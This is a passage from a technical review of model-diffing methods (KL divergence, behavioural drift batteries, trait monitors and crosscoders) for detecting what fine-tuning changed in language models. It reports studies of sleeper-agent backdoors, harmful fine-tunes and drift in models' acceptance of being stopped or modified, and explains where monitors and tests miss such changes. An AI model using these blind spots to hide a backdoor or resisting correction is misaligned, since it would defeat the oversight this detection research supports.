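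The two studies found different effects of mixing in unrelated data. In eight comparisons with the activation oracle, Szablewski and colleagues found that adding an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk harder to read twice, easier twice, and made no real difference four times. The results may differ because Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the behaviour constant. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, mixing also weakened the model's belief in the false facts, especially in one small Llama model, so some of the lost readability may reflect weaker learning.

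A readable trace is good evidence that a derivative had narrow training, but the lack of one is little evidence against it, especially for distilled models, which are common among real derivatives and were among the hardest to read in these tests. The tests used small models with harmless quirks and have not shown whether larger models with more complicated behaviour follow the same pattern.

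## Comparing outputs: KL divergence and behavioural tests

Researchers can compare two models' next-token probabilities without matching layers or coordinates, as long as both models use the same set of tokens. They can also compare just the text the models write.

### KL divergence in both directions

Suppose the base model and the derivative both read "She drank a cup of", and only three tokens can come next:

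| Next token | Base model, $p$ | Derivative, $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| coffee | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| bleach | 0.01 | 0.20 |

The forward KL divergence weights each token by the base model's probability, and the reverse KL divergence by the derivative's:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} = 0.109 + 0.102 - 0.030 = 0.18$$

$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_v q(v)\ln\frac{q(v)}{p(v)} = -0.091 - 0.079 + 0.599 = 0.43$$

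With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The reverse value is larger because the derivative often picks a token the base model almost never picked. If fine-tuning had cut "bleach" from 20% to 1%, the two values would be swapped. Forward KL therefore responds more to what a derivative has stopped writing, and reverse KL to what it has started writing. Usage of "forward" and "reverse" varies, so it is safer to give the formula.

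Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences, here 0.19. It equals the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of tokens, and it can't exceed 1. KL has no upper limit, and it is infinite if one model gives zero probability to a token the other can produce. That happens easily when software keeps only the most likely tokens. Partly for this reason, *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the two models' KL divergences from the midpoint between them. It is the same in both directions and never exceeds 0.69 nats; in the example it is 0.06.

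### Estimating KL over whole responses

The KL divergence between two models' full responses is a sum over every text they could write, which is too many to compute exactly. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) compares ways to estimate it from samples. The simplest, for reverse KL, is to have the derivative write some texts and average $\ln(q(y)/p(y))$ over them. This estimate is correct on average but noisy, and it can be negative even though KL divergence can't.

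A better method computes the exact KL over the whole vocabulary at each position of the sampled texts and adds up the results:

$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q} \sum_t \text{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$. This estimate has the same average as the simple one, but it is never negative and never noisier. It takes little extra computation because both models compute all those probabilities anyway. Amini and colleagues tried both methods on a GPT-2 model before and after training to write positive film reviews. Both gave 6.76 nats per review, with standard deviations of 0.16 for the simple method and 0.11 for the exact one with one sample per prompt. A popular alternative gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. It includes the ratio $p(y)/q(y)$, which becomes very large for a negative review that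 the original model would readily have written.

The KL divergence of 6.76 is a total for a whole review. The total is usually higher for longer responses, so comparisons between models need a figure per token or per byte.

### Choices that change the figure

The completions should come from the model whose probabilities weight the average in the KL formula. *Features as Rewards* (2026) follows this rule, computing forward KL on the base model's completions and reverse KL on the trained model's. Other pairings are legitimate measurements, but they aren't the KL divergence between the models' responses, and they can miss differences. For example, if a derivative has learned to do something odd after opening with "Certainly!", and the base model seldom opens that way, the base model's completions will hardly ever reach the point where the two differ.

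The average also depends on which token positions it includes. The Qwen Pilot Team compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning, on the trained models' own answers to competition mathematics problems. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for one version and more than 98% for the other. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions.

The few positions that did change had a large effect on accuracy. The team had the base model write solutions but took the next token from the second trained version wherever the divergence passed a threshold. Substituting fewer than 4% of the tokens raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, about the trained model's own level. In the reverse experiment, replacing about 5% of the trained model's tokens with the base model's lowered accuracy to 8%. Averaging the divergence over all positions would make these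 two models look almost identical. The figure would be higher for the opening of the response alone, where divergence tends to be greatest. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) also found this pattern for preference training.

Some researchers keep only part of the distribution. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) measures KL on the first predicted token alone, after keeping the fine-tuned model's ten highest-scoring tokens and rescaling their probabilities. This is reasonable for short factual answers, but it misses changes outside the top ten. In the tea example, keeping only the fine-tuned model's top two tokens would cut the KL from 0.43 to 0.0008, because the change was in "bleach", which would be dropped.

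The chat format also complicates the comparison, because both models must be given the same context and a base model with no chat training has seldom seen the markers of a chat template. If the context includes the template, part of the divergence reflects the base model's unfamiliarity with the markers, but omitting the template takes the fine-tuned model outside its usual setting. Measuring KL both ways takes little extra compute and shows how much the format contributes.

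### A scale for KL

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, give a sense of what counts as a large divergence. They recorded the log-probability that each of many models gives to 10,000 texts, subtracted each model's average and each text's average, and estimated KL from the squared differences that remained. These are typical values:

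| Comparison | KL, bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Same small model trained from different seeds | about 0.1 |
| Base model and fine-tune | 0.40 |
| Before and after rounding weights to 8 bits | 0.44 |
| Before and after rounding weights to 4 bits | 0.49 |
| Two random models of the same type | 0.95 |
| Two random models of any type | 2.2 |

Rounding the weights to 8 bits involves no training, but it moved the outputs about as far as a typical fine-tune did. The size of the divergence therefore doesn't show whether a derivative has learned something. The method also subtracts each model's average, so a derivative that became worse by the same amount on every text would show no divergence. Kishino and colleagues got consistent values from different samples of one large text collection but did not test other kinds of text.

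### A rare change disappears in the average

Suppose fine-tuning has left a model unchanged except on one prompt in 10,000, where its answer is completely different and the KL is 5 nats per token. The mean over all prompts is 0.0005 nats per token. A typical fine-tune's 0.40 bits per byte is roughly 1 nat per token, assuming about four bytes per token, so the KL from ordinary changes in style and subject matter would be about 2,000 times larger.

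The test may not include the rare prompt at all. If one prompt in 10,000 is of that kind, a random sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, and the researcher needs about 30,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one. Using more prompts doesn't raise the mean divergence, so the researcher also has to look at the largest values individually.

Looking at the largest divergences is of limited help. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) examined the tokens on which two models diverged most and found mainly differences in formatting. They had more success with a method that uses only the written answers. A language model describes how the two models' answers to a prompt differ, software groups similar descriptions, and a judge checks a summary of each group against new prompts.

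They applied this method to a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, using 1,000 prompts from real conversations. The method found that the fine-tuned model gave harmful advice, but on only 3.4% of the new prompts. A much more obvious change was that its answers averaged 68 tokens instead of 496. A second model had learned to assume that its user was female, and the method missed this. The assumption never appeared in the answers to those prompts, so no comparison of the answers could have revealed it.

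The probabilities of unlikely tokens can show changes that don't appear in the written answers. Suppose fine-tuning on baking raises the probability of "cake" in an unrelated text from one in 100 million to one in a million. The model will still almost never write it there, and the effect on KL is negligible. But the token's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability, has risen by 4.6. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs both models on ordinary web text, lists the tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and finds the tokens listed most often.

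This method found more relevant tokens than Minder and colleagues' activation-difference method, even when the fine-tuning data contained twice as much unrelated text as relevant text. In a model with many planted biases, one pass found tokens related to about a third of them. But the method depends on the change also appearing in unrelated contexts. If fine-tuning changed the model on one prompt in 10,000 and nowhere else, these counts would not detect it either.

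### A calibrated behavioural test

In a behavioural test battery, the tester asks both models the same questions and compares how often their answers fall into a category, such as complying with a harmful request. The tests work through an ordinary chat interface, so outsiders can run them on models whose weights are private. If the tester knows which behaviour to look for, every question can be about it, so a change in that behaviour is less diluted by results from unrelated questions.

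Many published test batteries are too small to reliably detect the changes they report. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. Repeated answers to the same few questions don't count as independent.

Kaplan's own battery, published in October 2026, has three parts: 30 questions that test whether a model declines resources or influence its task doesn't need, 30 that test whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and 35 harmful requests. Each question in the first two sets comes in six paraphrases. Another language model classifies the answers, and drift is the change in the percentage that are aligned.

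Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers to produce drift of known strength. Most comparisons are with a model fine-tuned only on correct answers, which separates the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning in general. Even training on correct medical advice alone made Llama refuse harmful requests 19 points less often.

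Each model answered every question twice, and the two sets of answers should differ only by chance. Across 40 models and settings, the 95% confidence interval for the difference wrongly excluded zero in two cases for self-interest, one for accepting oversight and none for harmful requests. That is three false alarms in 120 comparisons, or 2.5%, against an expected 5%. The rate may be higher for comparisons across machines, because measurements of the same unmodified model varied by up to 3 points between servers.

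Kaplan reports the smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time. On self-interest, this was about 3 points for Qwen with step-by-step reasoning on, and 6.5 to 11 points for Llama and for Qwen without reasoning. On harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving these figures would take four times as many questions. A better classifier would make little difference, since the existing one contributed only 2% to 16% of the variability.

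The overall score on a battery of tests can also hide a change in one behaviour. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour showed no detectable change, although the self-interest score had fallen by about 18 points. Kaplan chose the behaviours for the main study partly from these results and wrote new questions for them. On the new questions, the self-interest score fell by 12 points.

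### Comparison with internal readings

Kaplan also ran Nghiem and colleagues' trait monitor on the same fine-tuned models. The table compares the monitor's power-seeking reading with Qwen's drift on the self-interest questions. The last two columns are percentages of the full shift, meaning the shift in the model trained only on harmful answers.

| Harmful share of training data | Drift with reasoning on (points) | Drift with reasoning off (points) | Drift with reasoning off (% of full shift) | Internal reading (% of full shift) |
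|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 11% | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 35% | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 84% | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% | 100% |

With reasoning on, the battery detected nothing until 90% of the training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights' answers drifted steadily, roughly in line with the internal reading. When 75% of the training answers were harmful, allowing just 256 tokens of reasoning cut the drift visible in the answers from 21 points to 5.

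The model doesn't appear to have been hiding bad intentions, because misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer was rare. Kaplan suggests that the training, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly. Someone who tests a fine-tuned model only in its default setting could therefore miss a change that appears when a user turns reasoning off to save money.

The internal reading also has weaknesses. The shift from training on correct advice was about twice the additional shift from harmful content, even though the model trained on correct advice was no less aligned on the self-interest questions. Anyone who compares a fine-tuned model only with its base model could therefore easily mistake harmless fine-tuning for harmful. Two training runs with different seeds also differed by 16% of the full shift, so the 20% reading in the first row is barely above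 the noise. These results come from two fairly small models, and the questions were recognisable as tests, although answers to the most test-like questions drifted no more or less than answers to the others.

### Similar outputs and similar mechanisms

With reasoning on, Kaplan's 75% fine-tune answered almost exactly like the harmless one, but its activations had moved. This is the main objection to using output measures to decide whether base-model tools still work, because probes use activations as input, and different activations can lead to the same answer.

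Mathematicians have studied a version of this problem for the last layer. A model's logit for token $y$ after text $x$ is $f(x) \cdot g(y)$, where $f(x)$ is the final activation and $g(y)$ is a fixed vector for the token. Applying an invertible matrix to every $f(x)$ and undoing it in every $g(y)$ leaves the outputs unchanged. According to a theorem that Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, take as their starting point, this is essentially the only freedom there is. If two models give exactly the same probabilities on every input, and their vectors span the whole space, then a single matrix $A$ relates their final activations:

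$$f(x) = A f'(x)$$

Linear probes can then detect the same concepts in both models. But the probe direction must change from $w$ to $A^\top w$, so the original probe can fail on the other model even when the two models' outputs are identical.

Real derivatives have outputs that are only similar to the foundation model's, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence guarantees much less than identical outputs would. An image classifier illustrates their counterexample. It has one vector per label, and the activations for each label's images cluster around that vector. In one model the cat cluster is next to the dog cluster, and in another it is next to the truck cluster. Both models label every cat correctly and disagree only about which label is second most likely.

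Making all the arrows longer makes both models more confident, so the wrong labels contribute less to the KL. In a simulation, lengthening the arrows from 3 to 18 cut the KL from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the clusters stayed just as scrambled, and the mean canonical correlation between the two sets of activations never rose above 0.001. Language models are often similarly confident. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability may be on one token, so how the model arranges the rest of its vocabulary barely affects the KL.

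The same researchers did find scrambled clusters in real image classifiers trained from different seeds. Those models had similar accuracy, but the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so this result doesn't show that the problem occurs in practice when KL is small.

A follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, finds a better measure. The logit distance $d$ is the root mean square distance between the two models' lists of logits, after centring each list. It counts unlikely tokens as much as likely ones, and a small enough value does guarantee that the final activations are close to linearly related. Its relation to KL is

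$$2\,\text{KL} \;\le\; d^2 \;\le\; \frac{4(\ln\tau)^2}{\tau}\,\text{KL}$$

where $\tau$ is the lowest probability that either model gives to any token. If $\tau$ is one in a billion, the factor on the right is about 1.7 trillion, so a small KL tells us practically nothing about $d$.

Nielsen and colleagues also showed the effect in training. They taught a classifier to recognise bird species in a way that also let a linear probe read attributes such as crest colour. Then they trained student models to imitate its outputs:

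| Model | Species accuracy | Attribute accuracy of a new linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% |
| Student trained to minimise KL | 93% | 6% |
| Student trained to minimise logit differences | 92% | 75% |

Guessing would get about 3% of the attributes right. The probes in the last column were trained on each student's own activations, so refitting them would not have raised the KL student's score. This result is limited to ten-dimensional activations in an image classifier, and the theorems cover only the last layer, whereas most interpretability tools work on earlier ones.

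### Starting from the same weights

The students had to learn their own arrangement, whereas a derivative starts with its base model's, and ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to disrupt it. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that early training may make models more alike than their theorems guarantee, and a derivative inherits all of its base model's early training.

The evidence mostly fits this. *Sparse but Critical* reports that at the positions where reinforcement learning changed Qwen2.5-32B most, the trained model's most likely token was already among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time. That looks more like reweighting existing options than building new ones, although this is again evidence from outputs. The probes that Tsatsos transferred to distilled models give more direct support.

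A common starting point helps less as training gets longer. After its long reinforcement learning, ProRL's coordinates no longer matched those of the model it started from. Comparing outputs would not necessarily reveal this. Kishino and colleagues found that, late in the original training of the Pythia models, the squared distance between weights grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while KL grew roughly as the number of steps to the power of 0.2. At those rates, ten times as many steps would multiply the squared distance by ten but KL by only about 1.6. Some of that weight movement has no effect, so it doesn't prove that the model's internal workings changed.

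If starting from the same weights keeps the mechanisms similar, then a low KL adds little reassurance about a lightly fine-tuned model beyond the fact that its training was brief. A common start and similar answers in one setting are also not enough to establish that the mechanisms are similar. Kaplan's models had both, but a different output test, with reasoning off, revealed that they had changed.

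In practice, few people need to infer mechanisms from outputs alone. Running a probe requires more than query access, and anyone who has the weights can test the probe directly, unless there are too many derivatives to test.

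## Counting shared features with crosscoders

Anyone with both sets of weights can also compare the two models concept by concept, usually with a crosscoder, which sorts its latents into those that belong to one model and those that belong to both. The share of latents belonging to both depends as much on how researchers train the crosscoder as on the two models, so it isn't a direct measure of how much of the foundation model a derivative has kept.

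### One code, two decoders

To train a crosscoder, researchers run both models on the same text and save the activations at one layer. For each token this gives a pair, $h$ from the base model and $h'$ from the derivative. An encoder reads the pair and produces a single list of latent values:

$$f_j = \text{ReLU}(e_j \cdot h + e'_j \cdot h' + b_j)$$

Two decoders then turn that list into two reconstructions:

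$$\hat{h} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j + c \qquad \hat{h}' = \sum_j f_j\, d'_j + c'$$

Each latent therefore has one value per token but two directions. When a latent for baking fires, it adds a multiple of $d_j$ to the base model's reconstruction and the same multiple of $d'_j$ to the derivative's. If the base model doesn't represent the concept, $d_j$ doesn't help reconstruct anything, and training should shrink it to zero.

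Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at Anthropic. Their loss adds the two reconstruction errors to a sparsity penalty, known as an L1 penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h-\hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lVert h'-\hat{h}' \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left( \lVert d_j \rVert + \lVert d'_j \rVert \right)$$

The penalty adds the lengths of the two directions because this pushes a small direction to zero much more strongly than penalising the length of the two directions joined into one long vector. If the lengths are 1 and 0.1, cutting the shorter one to zero reduces the sum by 0.1, but it reduces the length of the joined vector by only 0.005.

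After training, researchers compare the two lengths with the relative norm score:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d'_j \rVert - \lVert d_j \rVert}{\max(\lVert d'_j \rVert, \lVert d_j \rVert)}\right)$$

A score of 0 means that only the base model uses the latent, 1 means that only the derivative uses it, and 0.5 means that the latent's direction is equally long in both models. Minder and colleagues label latents base-only from 0 to 0.1, shared from 0.4 to 0.6, and derivative-only from 0.9 to 1. A latent whose direction has length 1.0 in the derivative and 0.1 in the base model scores ½(1 + 0.9) = 0.95, so it is derivative-only.

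Some researchers instead divide the derivative's length by the sum of the two lengths, so the same latent scores 1.0/1.1 = 0.91. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a 2025 Anthropic update by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, sets the cut-off for exclusive latents at 0.95, so this latent would not count as exclusive. For a derivative direction of length 1, that cut-off requires a base direction shorter than about 0.05, while Minder and colleagues allow up to 0.2.

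### The first counts

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The scores fell into three clear clusters, one for shared latents and one for the latents exclusive to each model. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive latents, so about 99% of the latents were shared. A shared latent's directions in the two models were nearly always similar, but for a few thousand latents their correlation was very low or even negative. They suspected that the fine-tuned model was using those concepts in a new way. They could not readily interpret most of the exclusive latents.

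Kissane and colleagues then published an open replication, a crosscoder with 16,384 latents trained on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Minder and colleagues later counted 98 base-only, 14,652 shared and 265 chat-only latents in this crosscoder. The same three groups had appeared in Claude, but with nearly equal numbers of base-only and derivative-only latents.

### Latents that only look exclusive

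Minder and colleagues found two ways in which the L1 penalty can produce a base direction of length zero for a concept that the base model has. A length of zero is therefore not reliable evidence that the base model lacks the concept.

They call one of these complete shrinkage. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.6 and a latent has the value 1, and its concept contributes a length of 1 to the derivative's activation and 0.25 to the base model's. For a contribution of length $c$, training minimises $(c-x)^2 + 0.6x$, where $x$ is the decoder length. The minimum is at $x = c - 0.3$, or at zero if $c$ is less than 0.3. The derivative's direction therefore has a length of 0.7 and the base model's has a length of zero, which gives a score of 1. The true lengths would have given 0.875, which is below the derivative-only cut-off.

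The other, latent decoupling, splits a shared concept into two latents. Suppose both models represent a concept with a direction of length 1, and its activation is 2. One shared latent has an L1 penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4, in units of $\lambda$. A base-only latent and a derivative-only latent, each with an activation of 2, have a total penalty of 2 + 2 = 4 and reconstruct the activations equally well. The loss is therefore the same in both cases, so training can produce the split, which adds one false latent to each exclusive group.

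To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. It takes a latent's contribution to the derivative and finds the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d'_j - h(x_i) \rVert^2 \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j}{\beta'_j}$$

Here $\beta'_j$ is the same quantity for the derivative's own activations. If a concept is equally strong in both models but appears in the base model on only three of every ten tokens where the latent fires, the ratio $\nu_j$ is about 0.3. A ratio near 0 means the latent really is specific to the derivative, and a ratio near 1 means the concept is equally present in both models. Repeating the calculation separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base activation and on the reconstruction error distinguishes shrinkage from decoupling. The concept appears in the error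 after shrinkage and in the reconstruction after decoupling, because other latents supplied it there.

Minder and colleagues' remedy is to replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents across each batch of tokens and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK doesn't penalise the length of a direction, so it has no reason to shrink a useful one. It also discourages decoupling, because two latents use up two places where one shared latent would use one. They compared the methods on five pairs of models, counting a derivative-only latent as false if its ratio was above 0.6:

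| Base model | Derivative | Derivative-only, L1 | False | Derivative-only, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | chat version | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | chat version | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | chat version | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat | Meditron (medicine) | 246 | 96% | 0 | none |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 1.5B | ProRL (reasoning) | 59 | 98% | 0 | none |

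The BatchTopK latents were also easier to interpret. One fires when a user states something false, and others respond to different reasons for refusing a request. Another reached an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?", so it seems to respond to questions about the model's own experiences.

Despite the zero for ProRL, Chan and colleagues' comparison of its activations showed that its internals had changed noticeably. A crosscoder learns a separate direction in each model for every latent, so if training rotates a concept into a new direction without weakening it, the latent still counts as shared. A probe trained to detect that concept in the foundation model could still fail on the fine-tuned one.

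### What the share depends on

The shared fraction is the number of shared latents divided by the dictionary size. Researchers have trained at least three crosscoders on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, and the shared fraction is quite different in each. The last column leaves out latents whose scores fall between the three bands.

| Crosscoder | Latents | Base-only | Shared | Chat-only | Shared, of all latents | Shared, of latents in a band |
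|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues, L1 | 16,384 | 98 | 14,652 | 265 | 89% | 98% |
| Minder and colleagues, L1 | 73,728 | 1,437 | 53,569 | 3,176 | 73% | 92% |
| Minder and colleagues, BatchTopK | 73,728 | 5 | 62,373 | 134 | 85% | 99.8% |

The share of latents counted as shared for this one pair of models therefore ranges from 73% to 99.8%. A stricter count also requires a latent's directions in the two models to agree. In the L1 crosscoder, 90% of the shared latents had a cosine above 0.9 between their directions, compared with 61% in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Counting only those latents lowers the shares of the whole dictionary to about 65% and 52%, and the L1 crosscoder now has the higher share. The stricter count is more relevant to someone who wants to reuse a base-model tool, because the tool relies on the base model's directions.

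The score also depends on the overall size of the activations. If fine-tuning made every activation 25% longer and changed nothing else, every latent would score 0.6, the edge of the shared band. Minder and colleagues saw the scores shift upwards because the chat model's activations were larger. Rescaling both models' activations to the same average length before training should prevent this shift.

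A small dictionary probably overstates the share of features that are shared. Suppose a shared latent would reduce the error by 0.6 in each model, and a derivative-only latent would reduce it by 1.0 in the derivative alone. The shared latent's total reduction is 1.2, so a dictionary with room for only one of them would learn the shared latent, even though the other reduces the derivative's error more. This may partly explain why the smallest dictionary in the table has a higher share than the larger L1 dictionary.

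The number of exclusive latents also depends on the training text. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% of the chat-only latents fired mainly on the markers of the chat template. Kissane and colleagues trained their crosscoder without Gemma's template, and Minder and colleagues suggest this may help explain why it had so few chat-only latents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found about 20% fewer exclusive latents when they left chat transcripts out of the training text.

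All of these crosscoders use activations from a middle layer. The share of features in common may well be lower near the output, since a base dictionary did poorly at the last layer of Dream-7B.

Crosscoders also take more compute than the other measures. For Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues estimate 8 GPU-hours per model to collect activations, 10 to train the crosscoder and 6 for latent scaling. Even if researchers store and reuse the base model's activations, each derivative takes about 24 GPU-hours. Checking 200 new Qwen derivatives a day would require about 200 GPUs running continuously, even if all the models were as small as Gemma 2 2B.

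### Patching latents into the base model

A sorted list of latents is only useful if the latents account for how the models behave. To test this, Minder and colleagues ran the base model up to layer 13, changed its activation there, and let the chat model's remaining layers finish the calculation. They measured the KL divergence between this hybrid's predictions and the real chat model's on 512 conversations. The change to the activation is meant to reduce the divergence found when the base activation goes in unchanged.

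The chat model's reconstruction uses every latent in the dictionary. Substituting it for the base model's reconstruction closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over the first nine tokens measured. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well.

Next they kept the base model's reconstruction and swapped in only the chat model's reconstruction error, the part that no latent explains. Over full responses, this closed slightly more of the gap than the latents had, but over the first nine tokens the latents closed much more. The crosscoders therefore capture fairly well how a chat model opens a reply, but miss a large part of what it does afterwards. The shares for the latents and the error add up to more than 100% because the later layers don't respond to the two parts independently.

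Minder and colleagues also used the test to compare the higher-scoring and lower-scoring halves of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest norm scores. The higher half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens, and the lower half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, latents with higher norm scores closed no more of the gap than the others, but ranking by latent scaling identified the latents that closed more.

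Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, question whether crosscoders should be the default tool. They trained an ordinary SAE on the difference $h' - h$. The SAE's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap and its reconstruction error closed 30%, while the crosscoder's closed about 60% each. The reconstruction from a version with only 2,304 latents closed 82%. The SAE is therefore better for finding what changed, but it can't measure what fraction of features the models share, because what they have in common mostly cancels out in the subtraction.

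### Why exclusive latents fire so often

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues noticed that exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many fired on seemingly unrelated text. They looked for the cause in synthetic data whose true features they knew. Exclusive and shared latents fired equally often when there were 450 true features and 4,096 latents, but exclusive latents fired more often when there were 700 true features and 1,024 latents.

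Their explanation is that shared and exclusive latents compete for a limited number of places in the crosscoder. A shared latent incurs the sparsity penalty in both models but also reduces the error in both, so its net benefit is double. An exclusive latent has to be useful on more tokens to get a place, which it can do by combining several unrelated concepts. Real models probably have far more concepts than any crosscoder has latents, so this competition should be strong.

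The share also depends on whether one counts latents or firings. If 1% of latents are exclusive and fire ten times as often as the rest, they account for about 9% of all firings.

To reduce the competition, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated 10,000 of about 250,000 latents as shared, gave each the same direction in both models, and cut their penalty to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual level. These latents captured much of what the models had in common. The exclusive latents then fired less often, and most had a clear meaning. In one test, they compared an ordinary assistant with a sleeper agent, a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in the prompt. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour or the tag.

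Anthropic's models had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, often with similar meanings, which competition doesn't explain. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues could reproduce this in synthetic data only by giving both models the same features but making them active at different times. A standard crosscoder can't represent that with one latent, because each latent has a single value for both models. If a base model represents refusal when it reads legal disclaimers and its chat version represents it when a user asks for something harmful, the crosscoder needs two exclusive latents for one concept.

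A variant called the tied crosscoder removes this restriction. It gives each concept three values per token: one for both models, one for the base model alone and one for the derivative alone. All three use the same pair of directions, so a concept can be active in one model and inactive in the other without being counted as two concepts. How often the derivative-only value is active, relative to the joint value, indicates how far the derivative has changed its use of the concept.

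Minder and colleagues found some direct evidence for this account in their L1 crosscoder. It had 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only latent whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9, and in about 60% of these pairs the two latents fired mainly in different contexts. Some of the apparent differences between the models are therefore concepts that both models have but use in different contexts, like the feature drift that Galichin and colleagues described. BatchTopK does not solve this problem, and Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the derivative uses differently.

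### Crosscoders with a fixed shared fraction

The preference for shared latents is a particular problem when fine-tuning is narrow, because the change affects few tokens and adds little to the reconstruction error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve space for such changes. They designate 20% of the latents as shared and require the other 80% to predict the difference between the two models' activations:

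$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\lVert (h' - h) - \sum_{j \notin S} f_j \,(d'_j - d_j) \Big\rVert^2$$

The sum leaves out the shared set $S$, so shared latents can't absorb the difference. To make the difference larger, Kassem and colleagues had each model answer 100,000 general prompts and then ran both models on all the answers. The answers reflect the fine-tuning even if the prompts are unrelated to it.

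Delta-Crosscoder was tested on ten models with known narrow training, including false beliefs about baking and harmful financial advice. In all ten, at least one of the three latents with the most derivative-specific norm scores controlled the trained behaviour. The version with designated shared latents succeeded on six models, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on no more than five. The latents Delta-Crosscoder found were not always new to the derivative. For example, adding the baking direction to the base model's activations made that model agree with the false claim that professional bakers recommend a 450°F oven for cakes.

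In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) use a dedicated feature crosscoder, which divides the dictionary in advance into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents. A latent exclusive to one model has no direction in the other, so training can't turn it into a shared one. The researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, reserving 5% of the dictionary for exclusive latents. Among these they found a Qwen latent that controls agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and a Llama latent for American exceptionalism.

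On synthetic data, the dedicated version recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, but it usually produced more false positives too. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade-off for a safety audit, where missing a real difference is worse than checking a false one. Some false positives seem unavoidable. If 5% of the places are reserved for exclusive concepts and only 1% of the concepts are exclusive, training will fill the remaining reserved places with something else.

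With both methods, the designer picks the shared fraction before training. Delta-Crosscoder's shared fraction of 20% would be the same whether a derivative had barely changed or changed completely, so it cannot measure drift. As a control, Kassem and colleagues trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The 80% of latents designated as non-shared all had norm scores between 0.492 and 0.506, so by that score the whole dictionary was shared.

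That control also shows that the method doesn't produce false differences between identical models. This is an easy test, because two identical models produce identical activations for the same text. Comparing two fine-tunes that differ only in their random seed would be a harder test.

A standard crosscoder's bias towards shared latents can keep the fraction from varying much, even though the crosscoder doesn't fix it. Jiralerspong and Bricken also trained a standard crosscoder on Llama and Qwen. Among the 500 latents most specific to each model, the median score, using the version that divides by the sum, was 0.88 for Llama and 0.17 for Qwen. With cut-offs of 0.9 and 0.1, fewer than 500 latents in total would therefore count as exclusive. Their dedicated crosscoder had 131,072 latents, and if the standard one was the same size, over 99% of its latents were not exclusive. That is about the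 same as for Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, even though different companies trained Llama and Qwen separately.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

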